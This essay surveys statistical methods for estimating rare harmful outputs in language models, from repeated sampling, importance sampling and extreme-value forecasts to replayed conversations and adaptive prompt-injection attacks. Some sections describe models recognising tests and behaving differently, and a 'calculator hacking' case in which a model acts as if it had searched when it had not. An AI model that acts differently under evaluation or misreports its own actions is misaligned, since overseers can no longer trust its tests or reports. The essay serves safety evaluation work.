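Many red-teaming studies record a single answer to each prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested how much this misses. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get round the models' safety training. For each request, they compared one answer, built by always choosing the most likely next word, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

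| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If a request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, ten repetitions will all get harmless ones 99 per cent of the time, so a few repetitions are unlikely to reveal the problem. But when more repetitions produce more flagged answers, some of the increase may come from grader errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would have a 63 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless answers to the same request.

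Small changes in wording also had large effects. Angell's group had another model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent with the worst of 25 rewordings. A clean result for one version of a question is therefore weak evidence about the others.

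Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid generating 10,000 answers per request. They altered the model's internal activity so that it refused less often, then sampled answers from the altered model. Once weighted to correct for this change, the results matched those of ordinary sampling but required only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. With 500 answers, they could estimate failure probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary answers would contain no failure 95 per cent of the time.

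The method can go badly wrong if the unsafe version fails differently from the original. Suppose the original gives one kind of harmful answer once in a million times and another kind once in 10,000. If the unsafe version produces the rarer kind half the time and the other kind almost never, 500 of its answers will give an estimate of about one in a million, which is 100 times too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. A reader's comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a similar case, in which the unsafe version learns to use one insult while the original model would use another.

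*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates answers only from the original model, without using a second one. It periodically moves the remaining budget to unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in a failure. Like multilevel splitting, this works only if the signal used to rank unfinished answers predicts which ones will end in a failure.

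### Forecasting from the highest observed probabilities

Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast failures in a large deployment from a small test without any. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability $p$ that it produces the behaviour in question, and convert it to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

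In a simplified example, the most susceptible prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the most susceptible in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. With ten times as many prompts, the exponent is multiplied by two thirds, from −6 to −4. If each further tenfold increase has the same effect, the exponent is −2.67 for 10,000 prompts and −1.78 for 100,000. The forecast elicitation probability for the most susceptible of 100,000 prompts is then about 1.7 per cent, although a tester who took one answer from each of the first 1,000 would almost certainly have seen no failure.

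Jones's group tested the method on four Claude models, using prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other harmful answers. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, 72 per cent were that close, and about a third were too low.

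These forecasts assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that nobody adapts to the model. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In an example chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the other 2,050.

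A forecast can be too low because the highest scores rise faster than a straight line, or because the small test contains no example of a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. A better forecasting formula can't solve the second problem if the model's behaviour on common prompts is a poor guide to its behaviour on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrain the model so that its highest scores follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared error by a median factor of 3.3. The training needs examples of the rare prompts, so it can't be expected to help with kinds nobody has collected.

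Angell and colleagues made accurate predictions for unseen prompts by estimating the probability of any harmful answer, not just one particular sentence. But they split their reworded requests at random, so most of the "unseen" prompts were probably new versions of questions already in the test. Predicting the response to a reworded question is easier than predicting the response to a new kind of question.

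### Estimating a probability without finding a failure

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes Dijkstra's point that there are too many inputs to search, and proposes estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour without having to find an example of it.

In theory, finding a failure can be much harder than estimating its probability. A hash function, for example, scrambles its input into a string of fixed length. Finding an input that gives a particular string is practically impossible for a good hash function, but the probability of that string is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A search can therefore turn up no failures because they are hard to find, even if they aren't especially rare.

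In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared both approaches on very small models with one, two or four layers. Each method had to estimate the probability that a model's most likely next token (a word or part of one) would be a particular token, given an input of tokens drawn independently at random. They established the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs per case and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could then run the model only 65,536 times.

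Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that produce the word. Another, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, can make an estimate without finding such an input. It records the model's internal activity on random inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of those that would produce the word. The importance-sampling methods were more accurate, and all three beat ordinary sampling.

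That ranking depends partly on how one scores an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities, which a tester of a new model wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the unadjusted estimates. For the rarest words, the methods that search for inputs that produce the word often found none and returned zero, as Part-X did on some of the driving requirements. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate because the two parts it recombines aren't independent.

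Parulekar and Liu also adapted multilevel splitting to the model's internal activity. Their method was less biased and usually performed best when the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the score penalized underestimates much more, the method that overestimates did better. For safety decisions, overestimating is often preferable to underestimating. However, these experiments used the same small models and single-word outputs, so the methods are far from being able to estimate how often an AI agent will damage a company's files during a long task.

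### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a simulated car, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested, because it can detect signs of a test in the prompt. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own conversations came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the runs in each group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

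In an unfavourable hypothetical case, a model breaks a rule in 1 per cent of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99 per cent of 10,000 test prompts, it will behave normally on only about 100, and there is a 37 per cent chance that it won't break the rule on any of them. The rule of three, applied to all 10,000 prompts, would then give an upper limit of 0.03 per cent, when the true rate is about 33 times that.

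A model's ability to recognise tests doesn't prove that it behaves differently in them. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in a test in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of runs in two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. A monitor also judged more often in those tests than in real conversations that this reasoning had affected the model's decisions.

Williams's group at OpenAI reduced the problem by replaying real conversations. They took de-identified conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next answer. The three rates of test recognition were then within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The sample also resembles actual use, so its failure rate is a forecast that the company can check after release.

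For GPT-5.4, the worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the live service, the same kind of reality gap as with cars. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

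Replaying conversations can't reliably reveal very rare failures either. Replaying a million conversations has a 90 per cent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. At a billion conversations a day, that failure would occur about 100 times daily.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, which resembles a falsification campaign that never uses one result to choose the next input. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) broke all 12 of the recently proposed defences it examined, using attacks adapted to each one. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring system. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports the success rates as over 90 per cent, and cites an earlier study in which adapted attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of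 eight defences.

These studies don't imply that every defence will fail. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker adapted its approach over hundreds of rounds to try to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

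Each attack depended on earlier ones, so the rule of three doesn't apply, and estimates of what the next attempt will find suffer from adaptive bias, as in fuzzing. Engineers can read the filter's code and work out what it blocks, which is a better reason to trust it than the clean result. They would also need to know how the study defined a leak. If the filter and the grader checked for the same text, the filter would pass by design, even if a secret leaked in another form.

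Defenders of red-teaming can reply that a long search by capable, well-paid people is informative even without a statistical guarantee. Bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find violations, provide such searches. Suppose participants spend 3,000 hours on one model and find none. If success comes at a constant rate per hour, the rule of three puts that rate below one per 1,000 hours. Similar people would therefore need at least 1,000 hours on average, enough to discourage someone who has only a weekend.

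This argument about effort is sound, but it depends on who takes part. The most capable attackers may stay away if a working method is worth more to them than the prize. At the limiting rate, attackers who together spend 100,000 hours could still succeed up to 100 times, and one published success reduces the effort for everyone else to almost nothing. Better automated attack tools would also shorten the search, so an estimate in hours should be reported with the tools the participants had.

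### How developers and international reports word clean results

Before checking GPT-5.4's behaviour in use, Williams and colleagues recorded the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above about 0.003 per cent. Their later audit found none. This is a good way to word a clean result because it specifies a population and a detection threshold. The threshold equals the rule-of-three limit for 100,000 clean conversations. At a billion conversations a day, up to 30,000 cases could still occur daily.

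The audit of OpenAI's traffic left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and software that uses the models directly. There is also little evidence that the audit would detect a new behaviour. It would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, often report a different kind of result, such as OpenAI's scores on "Challenging Prompts", which are taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. A perfect score is evidence that the new model no longer has those particular failures, but the prompts aren't a random sample of use. Among misbehaviours whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, these scores predicted the direction of the change 54 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for replayed conversations. A system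 card should therefore not present a good score on such prompts as a low failure rate.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose secretariat is at the British government's AI Security Institute, is more cautious. It describes pre-release tests that "could not rule out" that models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. This wording does not treat missing evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But no finite set of prompts can rule out every harmful answer, so the phrase is informative only if the testers also state which result would have satisfied them.

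The report's November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), concludes that sophisticated actors can bypass current safeguards. It calls the overall effectiveness of these measures uncertain, partly because evaluators have few shared metrics. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the 2026 edition still describes risk management techniques as "fallible" and warns that some models can change their behaviour when they recognise a test. The adaptive studies and the GPT-5.2 measurements support this wording, but it is too general to help choose between two models.

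| Possible wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "We found no violation in these 10,000 prompts." | the prompts, the number of answers to each, and the grader's error rate |
| "Fewer than 3 in 10,000 conversations of this kind contain a violation." | 10,000 clean conversations drawn at random from that kind of use, and a grader that misses almost nothing |
| "This failure is less common than in the previous model." | the same random conversations replayed with both models |
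| "Comparable attackers need at least 1,000 hours on average." | 3,000 hours of unsuccessful search by such people |
| "The model can't be made to do this." | a proof, or a barrier outside the model that engineers can analyse |

Any of these statements also needs to include a date, the model version, the standing instructions and the tools the model could use. A clean result for a model tested as a chatbot doesn't cover its use as an agent that can send email, even if the weights are the same.
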